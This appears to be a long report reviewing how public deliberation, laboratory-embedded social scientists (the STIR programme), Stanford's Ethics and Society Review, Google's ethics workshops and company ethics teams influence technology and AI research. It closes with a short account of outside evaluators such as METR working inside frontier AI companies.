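Members of the 2008 National Citizens' Technology Forum each spent more than 40 hours on it. Anthropic's participants voted on statements and OpenAI's judged sample answers, without weeks of reading and discussion. Yet both of these exercises have a better documented effect on a developer's decisions than the forum does. Influence seems to depend more on whether the recipient can act than on the depth of deliberation, although depth may matter more for the quality of the advice.

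### Whether participation only legitimises decisions

Critics of these exercises object that they lend public approval to decisions that powerful people have already made. Powell and colleagues make a version of this argument. Organisers choose the subject, write the background material and decide what counts as relevant, and careful facilitation can hide disagreement behind an apparent consensus. People with the most reason to distrust the sponsor may also be the least likely to volunteer.

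This objection applies only partly to the 2008 forum. No decision on human enhancement was waiting for approval, and the panels did not simply endorse the technology, since many members turned against particular uses. But the forum helped the national nanotechnology programme meet its legal duty to seek public input, and nobody in the programme had to act on that input.

Its organisers can reply that informed citizens are a result in themselves. The surveys support them, showing a modest benefit for the 70 or so people who answered both times. But deliberation among groups of 74 people cannot inform a whole country. The respondents also became less confident that officials would listen, which weighs against the claim that taking part empowers people even when it changes nothing.

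Advocates also hope that researchers who hear from the public will think differently about their own work. In Guston and Sarewitz's real-time technology assessment, deliberation was supposed to influence laboratory research in this way. The 2008 forum could not test whether it does, because the organisers gave their before-and-after questionnaires to the citizens and not to the five experts who answered questions online.

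For AI, the objection is strongest where a company asks the public only about matters it is comfortable leaving open. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta asked how a chatbot should behave, which a developer can adjust fairly easily in post-training. They did not ask participants whether to train a more capable model, how quickly to do it, or whether to release it. A company could answer the objection by asking a panel one of those questions before deciding, and promising beforehand to publish the panel's answer with the company's reasons for following or rejecting it.

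## Social scientists working inside laboratories

Erik Fisher, who led the laboratory programme at Arizona State University's nanotechnology centre, reached scientists more directly than the 2008 citizens' forum had. He arranged for social scientists and philosophers, most of them doctoral students, to join laboratories for about three months and talk to researchers about their current decisions. They reported changes in research practice far more often than Van Merkerk had after his workshops on medical chips. But like him, they ran the exercise and judged its effects themselves.

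### Midstream modulation

Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham set out the theory behind this work in 2006 and called it midstream modulation. Modulating a project means adjusting its course through small decisions, without stopping it or changing its purpose. *Midstream Modulation in Biotechnology Industry* (Flipse, van der Sanden and Osseweijer, 2012) describes three stages that a researcher should pass through in order.

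In de facto modulation, social influences shape the research whether or not anyone notices them. For example, a business partner's wishes may determine which experiments a team runs. In reflexive modulation, a researcher becomes aware of the partner's influence and thinks about it. In deliberate modulation, the researcher uses that awareness to make a decision, perhaps by consulting a second partner with different needs.

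The theory holds that awareness is necessary but not sufficient for deliberate change, so a study can find plenty of reflection and no altered decision. In *STIR*, a report on the laboratory project, Fisher and Guston (2012) add that a deliberate change may be merely "goal-directed", meaning that the researcher pursues the same goal more effectively, or "deliberative", meaning that the researcher has examined the decision more critically. Much of the later argument about the method concerns how often it produces more than goal-directed change.

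### The decision protocol

Fisher developed his method during 33 months in a thermal engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. Its main tool is a sheet of paper divided into quarters, which he calls a decision protocol. The visiting social scientist picks a decision that a researcher is facing, and they fill in the quarters together, discussing what the researcher wants to achieve, what is going wrong, what else might work and whom the research could affect. They repeat this over the following weeks. None of the headings is an ethical topic, so the protocol fits almost any technical choice, including the choice of data for an AI model.

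One researcher in the Colorado laboratory was growing carbon nanotubes with ferrocene, an iron compound, as the catalyst. In *From Anthropologist to Actant (and Back to Anthropology)*, the anthropologist Anthony Stavrianakis retells the case as Fisher taught it to his students. Slides by Fisher, published by the university's Consortium for Science, Policy and Outcomes (CSPO), record some of what the researcher said.

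| Heading | Meaning | The nanotube decision |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | A situation that calls for a commitment to some course of action | The researcher remarked that ferrocene was "messy" |
| Considerations | Anything that bears on the choice, such as goals, values and constraints | The laboratory director's design specified ferrocene and nothing else; the material was inadequate for the experiment |
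| Alternatives | The available courses of action | At first "I can only think of Ferrocene", then "Maybe ferrofluid" |
| Outcomes | The response, chosen from the alternatives in light of the considerations | Ferrocene had led to a "failed experiment"; ferrofluid was "turning out to be something" |

Ferrofluid is a liquid containing tiny magnetic particles. Gorman, Calleja-López and colleagues (2013) report in *Integrating Ethicists and Social Scientists into Cutting Edge Research and Technological Development* that the new compound raised the yield, made the process cleaner and fouled the instruments less. Stavrianakis adds that it was better for the environment and gave the whole laboratory a new line of inquiry.

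The case shows how the method can work. Fisher kept asking about a nuisance that the researcher had already mentioned, until the researcher thought of an option that the director's instructions had ruled out. Fisher did not know the answer himself and did not raise an environmental objection. But the cleaner option was also more productive, so the case does not show whether the researcher would have accepted a lower yield to reduce waste.

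Fisher worked closely with three researchers in this trial, and he reports that all three became more aware of the influences on their work. Only one changed his practice. Besides replacing the catalyst, that researcher altered his experimental set-up and waste disposal method, and wrote some safety rules.

### Getting into thirty laboratories

The National Science Foundation then paid for a larger test, called Socio-Technical Integration Research, or STIR. Fisher planned 20 studies, with ten doctoral students each visiting two comparable laboratories in different places. Other scholars joined, and Fisher's final report to the foundation covers 30 studies in 13 countries, in fields including nanotechnology, synthetic biology and neuroscience. Ideally, each study would last 12 weeks. The laboratory's own researchers decided whether to act on anything that came up.

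Many laboratory scientists were wary of the social scientists at first. When the political scientist Shannon Conley arrived at a genetics laboratory in Vancouver, its members feared that she had come to dig up dirt or to tell them how to be more ethical. She knew no genetics and could not work out their jargon by searching the internet. At their urging, she learned to run a polymerase chain reaction, a standard technique for copying DNA. Her teacher thought her result so good that he photographed it as an example for others, and she later taught the technique to a student in another laboratory who was struggling with it. Gorman and colleagues think this skill made her more of a member of the group.

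Few visitors need to go that far. Gorman and colleagues use the term "interactional expertise" for fluency in a field's language without the ability to do its research. Harry Collins, a sociologist who spent years among physicists studying gravitational waves, took a written test in which a physicist had to tell him apart from a real colleague, and the physicist picked Collins as the colleague. This result partly answers the worry in the Oak Ridge review of writing on nanotechnology that outsiders know too little about particular materials to be useful to a chemist. An outsider can learn enough to ask good questions, but Collins took far longer than 12 weeks to do so.

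Visitors also had to persuade researchers that laboratory work involved decisions. The director of Conley's laboratory told her, "We don't really make decisions around here." Fisher and Guston say that most visitors heard something like this early on. A participant in the same study exclaimed, "I guess this really is a decision!" at the end of one exercise with the protocol.

### What the thirty studies found

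In 28 of the 30 studies (93 per cent), the visiting social scientists found that researchers had come to see their work and its place in society differently. They recorded more deliberation about values in 83 per cent of the studies and practical adjustments to procedures or research directions in 66 per cent.

Visitors were free to experiment with the method. In 11 studies they often used the protocol to structure their conversations, in 11 they did so infrequently, and in eight they never did. Fisher compares the 22 studies that used the protocol this way with the eight that did not. The counts given here are calculated from his percentages.

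| What the visitor recorded | Used the protocol (22 studies) | Did not use it (8 studies) | All 30 studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberation about the wider aspects of the research | 21 (95%) | 4 (50%) | 25 (83%) |
| Adjustments to research practice | 20 (90%) | 0 | 20 (66%) |

The figures are consistent, since the two groups add up to the totals that Fisher reports for the whole project.

Chance is a poor explanation for the difference in the second row. Ten of the 30 studies recorded no adjustment, including all eight done without the protocol. If the protocol had no effect, the probability that all eight would fall among those ten is about 1 in 130,000. That calculation treats the studies as independent, which they were not, because many of the visitors did two. If 15 visitors had each done two studies and got the same result in both, the probability would be about 1 in 270, which is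 still small. The difference in deliberation could more easily be due to chance. Even if all 30 studies were independent, a gap at least that large in the protocol's favour would appear by chance about once in 90 times.

Fisher finds it most striking that all 11 studies that made frequent use of the protocol recorded adjustments. This is weaker evidence that frequent use matters than it seems, because nine of the 11 studies that used the protocol infrequently must have recorded adjustments too. Chance alone would put both studies without adjustments in the infrequent group about one time in four.

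Ruling out luck does not show that the protocol caused the changes, because nobody assigned it at random. A visitor would have found it easy to bring out the sheet every week in a friendly laboratory, where researchers may also have been readier to change things. Busy or suspicious hosts might have led a visitor to drop the protocol, and might have changed nothing with or without it. Visitors who believed in the method were probably more likely both to use it and to notice results.

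The protocol may also have affected which changes were recorded. Its users had dated notes on what a researcher had been considering and which options were open, so they could easily spot a later change that someone who only observed and chatted might have missed. In every study, the visitor decided what counted as an adjustment and whether it was connected with the conversations. To separate the protocol's effect on the research from its effect on the record, Fisher could have randomly chosen which laboratories used it, and asked someone who did not know which had been chosen to look for changes in the laboratories' notebooks and waste records.

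### What the laboratories changed

An "adjustment" could be almost anything, and Fisher does not count the different kinds in his final report. The examples he and his colleagues describe fall mostly into three groups.

Some changes made research more efficient. One laboratory shortened a treatment process by nearly 15 hours, and another found a new approach to an experiment that had failed. Scientists valued these results, but they would have welcomed the same suggestions from a visiting chemist. Such changes counter the fear that social scientists slow research down. Stavrianakis recalls that Fisher wanted to "give the lie" to this idea, which may explain why his accounts give such examples prominence.

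Other results concerned safety. After the Dutch philosopher Daan Schuurbiers raised critical questions about ethics and safety in a talk to one laboratory, its members argued, and several began to wear their lab coats again. In an environmental engineering laboratory, a visitor asked how researchers disposed of nanomaterials. One researcher called the conversation a waste of time and dismissed the idea that the public might be concerned. Soon afterwards he stopped putting the materials in the municipal rubbish and called a meeting to decide whether they were hazardous waste, but the group could not settle the question. This is one of the better results because the researcher gave up a convenient practice and the discussion exposed a gap that a laboratory could not fill by itself.

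Changes in the direction of research were rarer in these accounts, and mostly technical. One researcher was studying whether nanoparticles in dishwasher detergent stick to plates, and had found nothing during the wet part of the cycle. He moved to the dry part, an idea that had come up during an earlier session with the protocol, and the results were revealing. In another case, a moral consideration affected a scientific choice, though only the choice of material. A student working with Schuurbiers chose to clone a mouse gene instead of a human one because "where it comes from is a bit ethical".

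A few results fit none of these groups. Conley's laboratory started a newsletter for patients. A philosopher told another laboratory that it was justifying its work with two contradictory visions of the future. The director suggested that it might soon be time to reconsider the research agenda, but Fisher and Guston do not report that he did. In none of their examples did a laboratory give up a project or an application because of its social effects.

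A year and a half after Schuurbiers left one laboratory, its director said that some of the changes had "stuck" and others had not. He thought the ones that lasted were those connected to a student's own motives for doing the research. If he was right, a visiting social scientist's influence depends heavily on what researchers already care about.

### A biotechnology company

STIR took place mostly in universities, although companies do most research and development. Phelps and Fisher (2011), in *Legislating the Laboratory?*, studied a nanomaterials company to see whether the American nanotechnology law's requirements to promote the technology and to take precautions conflicted in practice. Flipse and colleagues then tried the STIR method at DSM, a Dutch company with more than 22,000 employees.

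Steven Flipse met individually with five DSM researchers between October 2009 and February 2010. All five were working on a process that would use micro-organisms to make an ingredient from renewable sources, replacing one made from petrochemicals. He interviewed each researcher before and after ten weekly sessions with the protocol. He also signed a confidentiality agreement. He added an economic perspective to the protocol's social and technical ones because business reasons matter so much in a company.

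One geneticist's case illustrates the three stages. The de facto influence was the company's business department's refusal to let him present a poster at a conference. While talking with Flipse, he began to consider what competitors could learn from the poster and how the refusal fitted the company's claim to practise open innovation. He decided to lobby for permission to speak the following year. About two months later he had permission to speak at a conference and was arguing that the company needed to convince the market that its process was greener than a rival one.

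Flipse and colleagues present this as deliberate modulation, but they also mention that Flipse discussed the matter with the executives and the team leader. The geneticist may have succeeded because an outsider took up his case. Moreover, he changed his argument to management, while the micro-organism stayed the same. The researchers in the other four main examples did not redesign any part of the process either. One organised a symposium on communicating results, including those on sustainability, and another planned to collect information to persuade the business side to accept a certain machine.

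The evidence of greater awareness is uneven. Before the sessions, the geneticist could not name an ethical or social issue in his work, but afterwards he talked readily about objections to genetic modification. A colleague gave almost the same answer both times, saying that the product was meant to be green and that the team was calculating its environmental impact.

The researchers liked the sessions. Four of the five at first saw them as something extra, but by the end all five accepted them as part of their work. One thought they had saved him time elsewhere. DSM's managers agreed that individuals had benefited but had hoped for a clearer advantage to the company.

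Flipse and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have learned to give the answers Flipse wanted, and that they might return to old habits once he left. They reply that the researchers also took action, such as organising the symposium, and that participants checked the interpretation of the results. Both replies have some force, but the study had no comparison group and ended with the last interview. It shows that a company will admit a visitor for three months and that its researchers may enjoy the visit, but not whether the visit affects what the company makes.

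### Dependence on the host

Rip and his colleagues recognised that social scientists may find it hard to criticise the people who let them into the laboratory. *Mapping the Integrative Field* (Fisher, O'Rourke and colleagues, 2015) lists this among several objections scholars have raised to such collaborations. Visitors may lose their critical distance and become loyal to the scientists' plans, and the imbalance of power may prevent any real collaboration from the start. Flipse and colleagues admit that criticism must remain "research tolerable" for the visitor to stay on good terms with researchers and managers.

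The social scientists in STIR had some protection because they didn't take money from their host laboratories or answer to them. They could publish unwelcome findings without losing their income, but they still needed the laboratories' permission to enter.

Other critics say that the results are few, or confined to a small number of people and places. Fisher and colleagues grant that it is fair to ask whether even demonstrable results are worth the time both sides spend. They call for studies that evaluate how well the interventions work and compare different methods. Fisher and Guston respond that the small changes are proofs of concept, and that scientists who have seen their own practice improve will be better able to consider society's concerns later. This is plausible, but interviews during a three-month visit cannot test such a long-term claim.

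### Goals left unquestioned

Stavrianakis, one of the ten original STIR students, makes a more fundamental criticism. He argues that the protocol helped scientists reflect on how to reach their goals, but not on the goals themselves.

His main example comes from a laboratory in Basel, where a researcher he calls Giovanni was designing a process to make the precursor of an antibiotic. Resistant infections made the drug valuable, but few pharmaceutical companies were investing in antibiotics. Under "alternatives", Giovanni said he could make enough for clinical trials and look for a partner, or approach cosmetics companies, since the drug also worked against acne. The project's director had justified it as saving lives, but Giovanni was not troubled that it could become a skin treatment. Stavrianakis typed up the sheet and gave him a copy, hoping to provoke further thought. About a week later,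 Giovanni said that a large pharmaceutical company had recruited him.

By then, Stavrianakis had taken out a blank sheet more than a hundred times in Basel, so lack of practice does not explain the result. Giovanni already understood that he needed a job and wanted some use for his work, and describing these constraints did not ease them.

Fisher's reply starts from what researchers will accept. He told his students that scientists are highly autonomous and that attempts to control them from outside had been ineffective, whatever their merits. A visitor who begins with the researchers' own problems at least gets a conversation, which may lead to wider questions. In one case, a routine question about disposing of nanomaterials led to a debate about what counts as hazardous.

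A 2010 workshop showed how hard it was to get further. Schuurbiers distinguished first-order learning, in which scientists get better at pursuing their existing interests, from second-order learning, in which they examine the values and assumptions behind their research. His example of the second was the choice of a mouse gene. Fisher was unconvinced and asked whether the concern about that choice had lasted or affected anything later. He suggested that they might need to return to first-order learning to see a change in practice.

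Fisher was right to ask for consequences, since it is easy to get scientists to say something thoughtful. But his standard favours changes that appear within 12 weeks, and a scientist can replace a catalyst much faster than a laboratory can reconsider its purpose. The researchers whom the visiting social scientists met most often also had little power over that purpose. The nanotube researcher's director had written the experimental design, and DSM's executives decided what the geneticist could reveal.

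### Four ways to work with researchers

STIR is one of several methods that bring outsiders into technical work. Fisher and colleagues compare four of them by asking whether each introduces new values or serves the researchers' existing ones, and whether it relies on the outsiders' expertise or develops abilities that the researchers already have.

| Method | What the outsiders do | Values | Abilities | Aim |
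|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Practices | Anthropologists and ethicists define problems jointly with biologists | New | The outsiders' | Reform the research |
| STIR | A visitor questions researchers about their decisions | New, but drawn out of existing ones | The researchers' | Make researchers question their habits |
| Toolbox Project | Facilitators run workshops where team members compare their assumptions about research | Existing | The researchers' | Help the team work together |
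| Value Sensitive Design | Designers study whom a technology affects and build those people's values into it | Closer to existing | The outsiders' | Add what the project lacks |

Value Sensitive Design has the closest ties to computing, the field where it is mainly used. The Toolbox workshops resemble some of the ethics workshops that AI research organisations now hold. Fisher and colleagues placed the methods by judgement and did not measure the methods' results. They also warn that real projects often mix approaches.

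The comparison is most useful for showing the risk of each position. Outsiders who try to reform a laboratory may be ejected from it. Those who only help it meet its own goals are easy to co-opt. If social scientists supply all the ethical expertise, engineers may conclude that ethics is no longer their job. If they mainly ask awkward questions, as STIR's visitors did, researchers can resist. Fisher and colleagues suggest that visitors borrow from the opposite approach, so that someone who unsettles researchers also offers practical help. Conley did this when she learned to copy DNA, and the laboratory later let her lead a discussion of responsible innovation.

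## Ethics review and ethics workshops in AI research organisations

The social scientists who visited laboratories for STIR could question a decision but had no power to delay it. At Stanford University, a faculty panel can hold up an AI research grant until the applicants answer its questions. Google's ethicists have run workshops at the request of engineering teams. Some medical AI projects and technology companies have ethicists work alongside developers from week to week.

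### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

In the United States, university committees called institutional review boards protect people who take part in research. Under federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying the results. Many boards therefore decline to review AI projects without human participants, even if the finished program could put people out of work or help a government spy on them.

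Stanford set up the Ethics and Society Review in 2020 to fill this gap. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe its first year, when it reviewed applications to a Stanford institute that funds AI research. The process has six steps:

1. Applicants add a statement of a page or more to their proposal. They describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, and explain how their design will reduce those risks.
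2. The institute judges scientific merit as usual and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different field. They score their concern from one to five and write comments.
4. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals and decides which applicants must reply.
5. Those applicants answer the comments and commit to specific precautions, sometimes over several rounds.
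6. The panel makes a recommendation, and the institute releases the money.

The institute still makes the final decision, but every applicant must go through the review. The review therefore reaches researchers who would never volunteer for one, usually before they have collected data or built anything. Van Wezel and colleagues recommended similar timing after finding that Dutch nanotechnology students had taken their assessment course too late. According to the programme's web page, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the panel's exchange with applicants takes one to two weeks.

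The researchers behind one large proposal planned to test AI tutors online and in schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would replace teachers and which pupils would supply the data. It also pointed out that a program rewarded for keeping pupils engaged might neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers agreed to design the system for use with a teacher in the room, test it with diverse groups and consult experts on educational equity throughout. Schot and his colleagues had hoped that constructive technology assessment would produce such design requirements.

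The panel achieved less with a project to measure stress at work. The applicants recognised that employers or governments could use the method for surveillance, but at first they promised only to take privacy seriously. After the panel asked for specific safeguards, they explained how they would protect their own data, but not how to limit the risks once a company sold the technology. In the end they promised to describe the design's privacy features in every paper, and the panel accepted this, although an employer who wanted to monitor staff could ignore those descriptions.

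### How much the review influenced researchers

The panel considered 41 proposals in the first year. It asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller "seed" projects to reply. Three of those ten went through more than one further round. The panel eventually supported all 41 proposals.

In 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised a risk that the applicants had missed. Panel members wrote most often about harm to particular groups, and applicants about whether their data represented everyone.

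Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the seed-grant researchers and heard from 23 projects. Fifty-eight per cent of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their research, and all were willing to go through it again. The published percentages are consistent with 15 of 26 respondents reporting an influence. With so few respondents, the 58 per cent figure is imprecise, and Stanford University gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 37 to 77 per cent.

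Interviews with 16 researchers help clarify what "influenced" meant. Four named a specific change they had made. Bernstein and colleagues say one of these changes was to the question guiding the research, although the engineer they quote was more tentative: "we might flip our whole research approach to being about privacy". Six expected an effect but were too early in their projects to identify one, and five reported none. The remaining researcher said the panel's comments concerned data the team had already collected.

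The review also worked because teams wanted to avoid embarrassment. One engineer described a team spending two hours thinking of bad uses for its technology so that the panel would not raise one the team had missed. Seventy-three per cent of survey respondents thought the process made public criticism of their project less likely. These motives are self-interested, but they can make people think about harm. The most common complaint was that the review gave too little guidance. A medical researcher wanted help deciding how serious each concern was and whether the project's benefits outweighed it.

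The interviewers came from outside the panel and the funding programme, which makes this evaluation more independent than most in nanotechnology. But Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know what researchers had thought or done about ethics beforehand, and that a few researchers had applied for this grant because it included the review. They also had no comparison group of similar projects funded without a review.

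By November 2024 the review had covered more than 160 proposals worth more than $67 million, from over 250 researchers, according to a letter to the National Science Foundation from the organisers and colleagues at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024). Bias had come up in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, deliberate misuse in 61 per cent and worsening inequality in 60 per cent. The organisers had also given applicants a fuller template, with questions such as whose interests a project leaves out.

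In one case in the letter, a team that wanted to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic realised that someone could use its program to design poisons. The panel encouraged stronger precautions. The researchers consulted federal policy makers, companies and other scientists, concluded that existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel. The case led the organisers to begin developing a framework for dealing with misuse of AI in biomedicine.

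Stanford HAI gives no new figures on how often researchers changed their plans, so the first-year survey remains the main measure of influence. The growth that Stanford HAI describes is also limited to Stanford. The Stanford Daily, the student newspaper, reports that researchers have asked the panel to look at projects outside the formal grant process. The organisers want the National Science Foundation to ask all its applicants about possible harm, which would extend the practice to universities across the country.

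A company that finances its own research does not need the foundation's money, so Bernstein and colleagues suggest that companies make some other scarce resource, such as permission to hire staff or interns, conditional on a review.

### Google's Moral Imagination workshops

Between 2019 and 2025, ethicists at Google held more than 70 "Moral Imagination" workshops for about 1,000 people in its product and research teams. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (Lange, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) defines moral imagination as the ability to recognise that one's view of a decision is limited and to imagine other views of it. The workshops are meant to persuade engineers that ethics is part of their job.

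A team takes part voluntarily, usually because its leader or a member proposed it. The facilitators first meet that person to learn about the project and agree on goals. They then write a "technomoral scenario", a story set in a future where the team's technology raises ethical problems.

The workshop lasts one or two days and has three phases. In the first, participants discuss the scenario in the roles of users, affected communities, regulators or people who want to abuse the technology. In the second, they speak for themselves again and discuss which values are at stake, whose interests the technology affects, what their own responsibilities are and what they do not know. In the third, they write "responsibility objectives", which commit them to specific investigations, design changes or reviews. They are supposed to add these objectives to the planning documents they already use.

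Van Merkerk brought doctors and insurers together with chip researchers, whereas Google's engineers play the roles of outsiders, such as regulators, themselves. Role-play is easier to arrange and keeps an unreleased product confidential, but it limits the objections to those the engineers can think of.

### Why some workshops fail

Lange and colleagues argue that engineers engage with a workshop only if they trust it enough to take it seriously. They call this "epistemic trust", divide it into five dimensions, and list 24 ways a workshop can lose it.

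| Dimension | What participants need to believe | One way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The discussion concerns their own work | The scenario is so remote that engineers do not recognise their product |
| Inclusivity | Everyone can speak and disagree | Senior engineers dominate and junior ones defer |
| Agency | The responsibility is theirs | Engineers say that the problem is one for lawyers or managers |
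| Authority | The facilitators are competent | A facilitator offers a solution that specialists abandoned years ago |
| Alignment | Ethics is compatible with the team's goals | The team's conclusions never reach its planning documents |

In one workshop, the lead facilitator made a mistake about how the team's networked system worked, and several engineers stopped participating. A second facilitator, who knew the technology better, admitted the error and explained how the ethical point still applied to the actual system. The engineers then rejoined the discussion and identified risks in the system's technical dependencies. Other workshops did not recover from similar mistakes. Some early workshops were also too general, like much of the writing on nanotechnology ethics, and discussed fairness or autonomy without connecting them to a technical choice.

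In another workshop, a senior manager described the project's ethical considerations as reasons for decisions the team had already made. He also posted his opinions in the group chat while everyone else was supposed to be thinking alone. The facilitators asked for written answers before the next discussion and invited junior engineers by name to speak. By the afternoon, some of these engineers were challenging what he had said. In some other sessions, calling on quiet people produced only short, reluctant answers.

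The facilitators considered a well-tailored scenario the most important factor in a workshop's success. They also found that the further a scenario looked into the future, the less relevant it seemed to everyday decisions. This is a practical reason to keep scenarios within what Lazar calls the technological horizon, whether he or Nordmann is right in their dispute.

Some of the failures have no simple remedy because fixing one makes another more likely. Facilitators can win engineers over by showing that ethics is good for the product, but then find it harder to question whether the team should build it at all. Time is also an obstacle, as teams approaching a launch tended to postpone taking part even though their decisions were about to affect the public.

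Lange and colleagues used no formal outcome measures and describe their findings as practitioners' hypotheses. They worked from facilitators' notes, workshop materials, interviews and Lange's observation of ten workshops. Every team had volunteered, so the researchers learned nothing about teams that refused. All seven had worked at Google for at least part of the project, Lange as a visiting researcher. Three still worked for Google or Google DeepMind and owned shares in the parent company.

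This evidence is more useful for showing how workshops go wrong than what good ones achieve, since facilitators have little reason to invent their own failures. Lange and colleagues report that teams continued to discuss their responsibility objectives after writing them into planning documents, while workshops that ended in general discussion usually had little visible effect afterwards. But they did not collect this information systematically, and the teams that wrote down their objectives may have been more committed from the start.

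Planning documents also change. One team shelved its objectives when a corporate reorganisation altered its project, but an internal website it had made about the ethical issues stayed in use.

Stavrianakis complained that STIR helped scientists pursue their goals without questioning them. The Google workshops are meant to go further by letting a team decide that it should not pursue an aim. None of the five episodes Lange and colleagues recount ends with a team dropping a project.

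### Ethicists who stay with a project

A development team makes decisions for months after a workshop ends. In "embedded ethics", a practice associated mainly with medical AI, an ethicist works with the developers throughout a project and can influence decisions by being present when the team makes them. The ethicist attends ordinary meetings, studies the relevant research, talks to clinicians and patients, and helps the developers deal with problems as they arise.

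Suppose a hospital is developing a program to find skin cancer in photographs. When the team gathers its training photographs, an embedded ethicist can check whether they include enough images of dark skin. Months later, when the developers must decide how readily the program should raise an alarm, the ethicist can ask patients how they would weigh a missed cancer against an unnecessary biopsy. A panel that read the grant proposal might have anticipated the lack of dark skin in the images, but it would not have had the test results the team needs to decide when the program should raise an alarm.

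An embedded ethicist stays longer than STIR's visitors did and contributes an analysis of the problem, so they are better placed to follow a decision to its conclusion. But the ethicist also becomes a colleague with a stake in the project's success, and is therefore more likely to lose critical distance.

Some technology companies have tried a similar arrangement. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) draws on interviews with 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight companies. One applied scientist's ethics team had been joining product teams for intensive projects, each time at a different stage, with different resources and a different view of what was going on. Before one major launch, the scientist was told that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

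That is one person's experience, but it shows that an ethicist can be close to a project without having a say in it. Measuring what embedded ethicists achieve would require early records and comparison groups, as would testing real-time technology assessment.

### Why influence over the product matters most

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed engineers, product managers and researchers in the United States between February and July 2023. They found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's plans, but a fix may delay a release or remove a feature, and the product team usually decides whether to accept it.

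For example, one ethics team added a fairness measure to the system its company used to test product changes, so engineers could see fairness results next to business results. A team member said that "getting it included is one thing, having people take action on it is another".

Ethics staff often had trouble with measurement too. One product team would not give them access to a version of its product that behaved as it would for customers, so they had to write programs to collect the data themselves.

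Several companies required ethics review before release, as they did privacy and security checks. Product teams supplied documents, ethics staff and senior managers examined them, and the company could insist on essential changes before launch. This is the nearest company equivalent to holding back a grant, and Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that it strengthened the ethics staff's position in negotiations. But the scientist whose findings would not matter worked at a company with such a procedure. In another dispute, ethics staff wanted a generative AI product to refuse certain sensitive requests because people could misuse it. The product team kept the feature, which it considered a selling point, but accepted stricter limits elsewhere.

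The number of reviews a company carries out is a poor measure of their effect. Suppose one company reviews 200 products a year and lets managers ignore the findings, while another reviews only 20 but will not release a product until its developers have fixed the serious problems. The second company's reviewers will probably prevent more harm, even though its annual report will look less impressive.

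Ethics staff succeeded most often when they could point to a legal requirement, a defect that would annoy customers or a public relations crisis. One interviewee said that a single lawyer could override any amount of disagreement among executives. But a product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to address a concern that posed no legal risk if doing so would hurt the product's results. Ahlawat and colleagues call the outcome "minimum viable ethics", after "minimum viable product", the software industry's term for the simplest version of a product that a company can release.

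Delay also leads to poor repairs. Product teams often turned to ethics staff near the end of development, when it was too late to collect better data, so they chose quick fixes. One company introduced a list of blocked words before a public demonstration, and the list broke some of its other systems. Interviewees who worked on generative AI said that companies had known about some problems before the press reported them but had not prioritised fixing them.

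Stronger laws would give ethics staff more leverage. But Waldman, whose research Ahlawat and colleagues draw on, found that companies responded to vague privacy laws by creating policies and procedures, which regulators and courts increasingly treated as evidence of compliance. An AI law that required a review without requiring any result from it could have the same effect.

Several interviewees thought it was right for product managers to make the final decision, since a model has to be useful and affordable as well as ethical. Ahlawat and colleagues did not interview those managers, who might have described the same disputes differently. Half the interviewees worked at social media companies, and none of the eight companies is named, so the findings may not apply to a developer of frontier models. The findings also date from 2023, and several interviewees had already lost their jobs or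 feared they would.

### Stated influence and observed change

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from participants saying that the process affected them, rather than from evaluators comparing what participants did before and after it.

| Method | Source of leverage | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Society Review | Grant money | Stated influence on research; written changes to some plans |
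| Moral Imagination workshops | The team's trust | Neither, beyond facilitators' accounts and occasional follow-up |
| Embedded ethics in companies | Presence in the team | Neither, beyond individual accounts |
| Company ethics teams | Law, customers, crises and support from executives | Stated influence, and stated failures |

The Stanford review comes closest to showing an observed change because it leaves a written record. Comparing the AI tutor team's first statement with its later commitments shows that the plan changed, but only a check of the finished project would show whether the researchers kept those commitments.

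Researchers can also observe the effects of ethics review at academic conferences, where reviewers can flag papers that raise ethical concerns and organisers can demand changes before accepting them. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that NeurIPS, a large AI conference, accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds in 2021, and that the organisers of ICLR, another large AI conference, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. These decisions are easy to count, but they come after researchers have finished most of the work. Earlier studies looked at isolated rounds of review, while the 2026 paper examines the effects of ethics flags as authors resubmit their papers, which can reveal changes that a survey would miss.

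Stanford could apply the same idea to grants with little extra work. Its panel already has each team's original statement, the comments and the final commitments, and the researchers' grant reports include a yearly check. An evaluator from another university could sample projects and see, for instance, whether the AI tutors still assume that a teacher is in the room. Google's facilitators could let an outsider check the responsibility objectives in much the same way a year after each workshop.

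## Outside evaluators placed inside frontier AI companies

By mid-October 2026, six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, were working inside Anthropic with company equipment and access close to an employee's. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR. People in the industry call evaluators who work this way embedded evaluators. Stanford's panel reads a proposal before research begins, and most outside testers receive a nearly finished model. An embedded evaluator can instead examine a frontier model while the company is still training it and its staff are already using it.

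### From finished models to the work behind them

METR's test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much an evaluator can do from outside. METR (2026) sent requests to the model over a network connection, read its unedited reasoning, and received OpenAI's written answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its account before publication. In January 2025, METR had argued that testing models before release is an inadequate way to manage risk, because a model can be dangerous while only its developer is using it.

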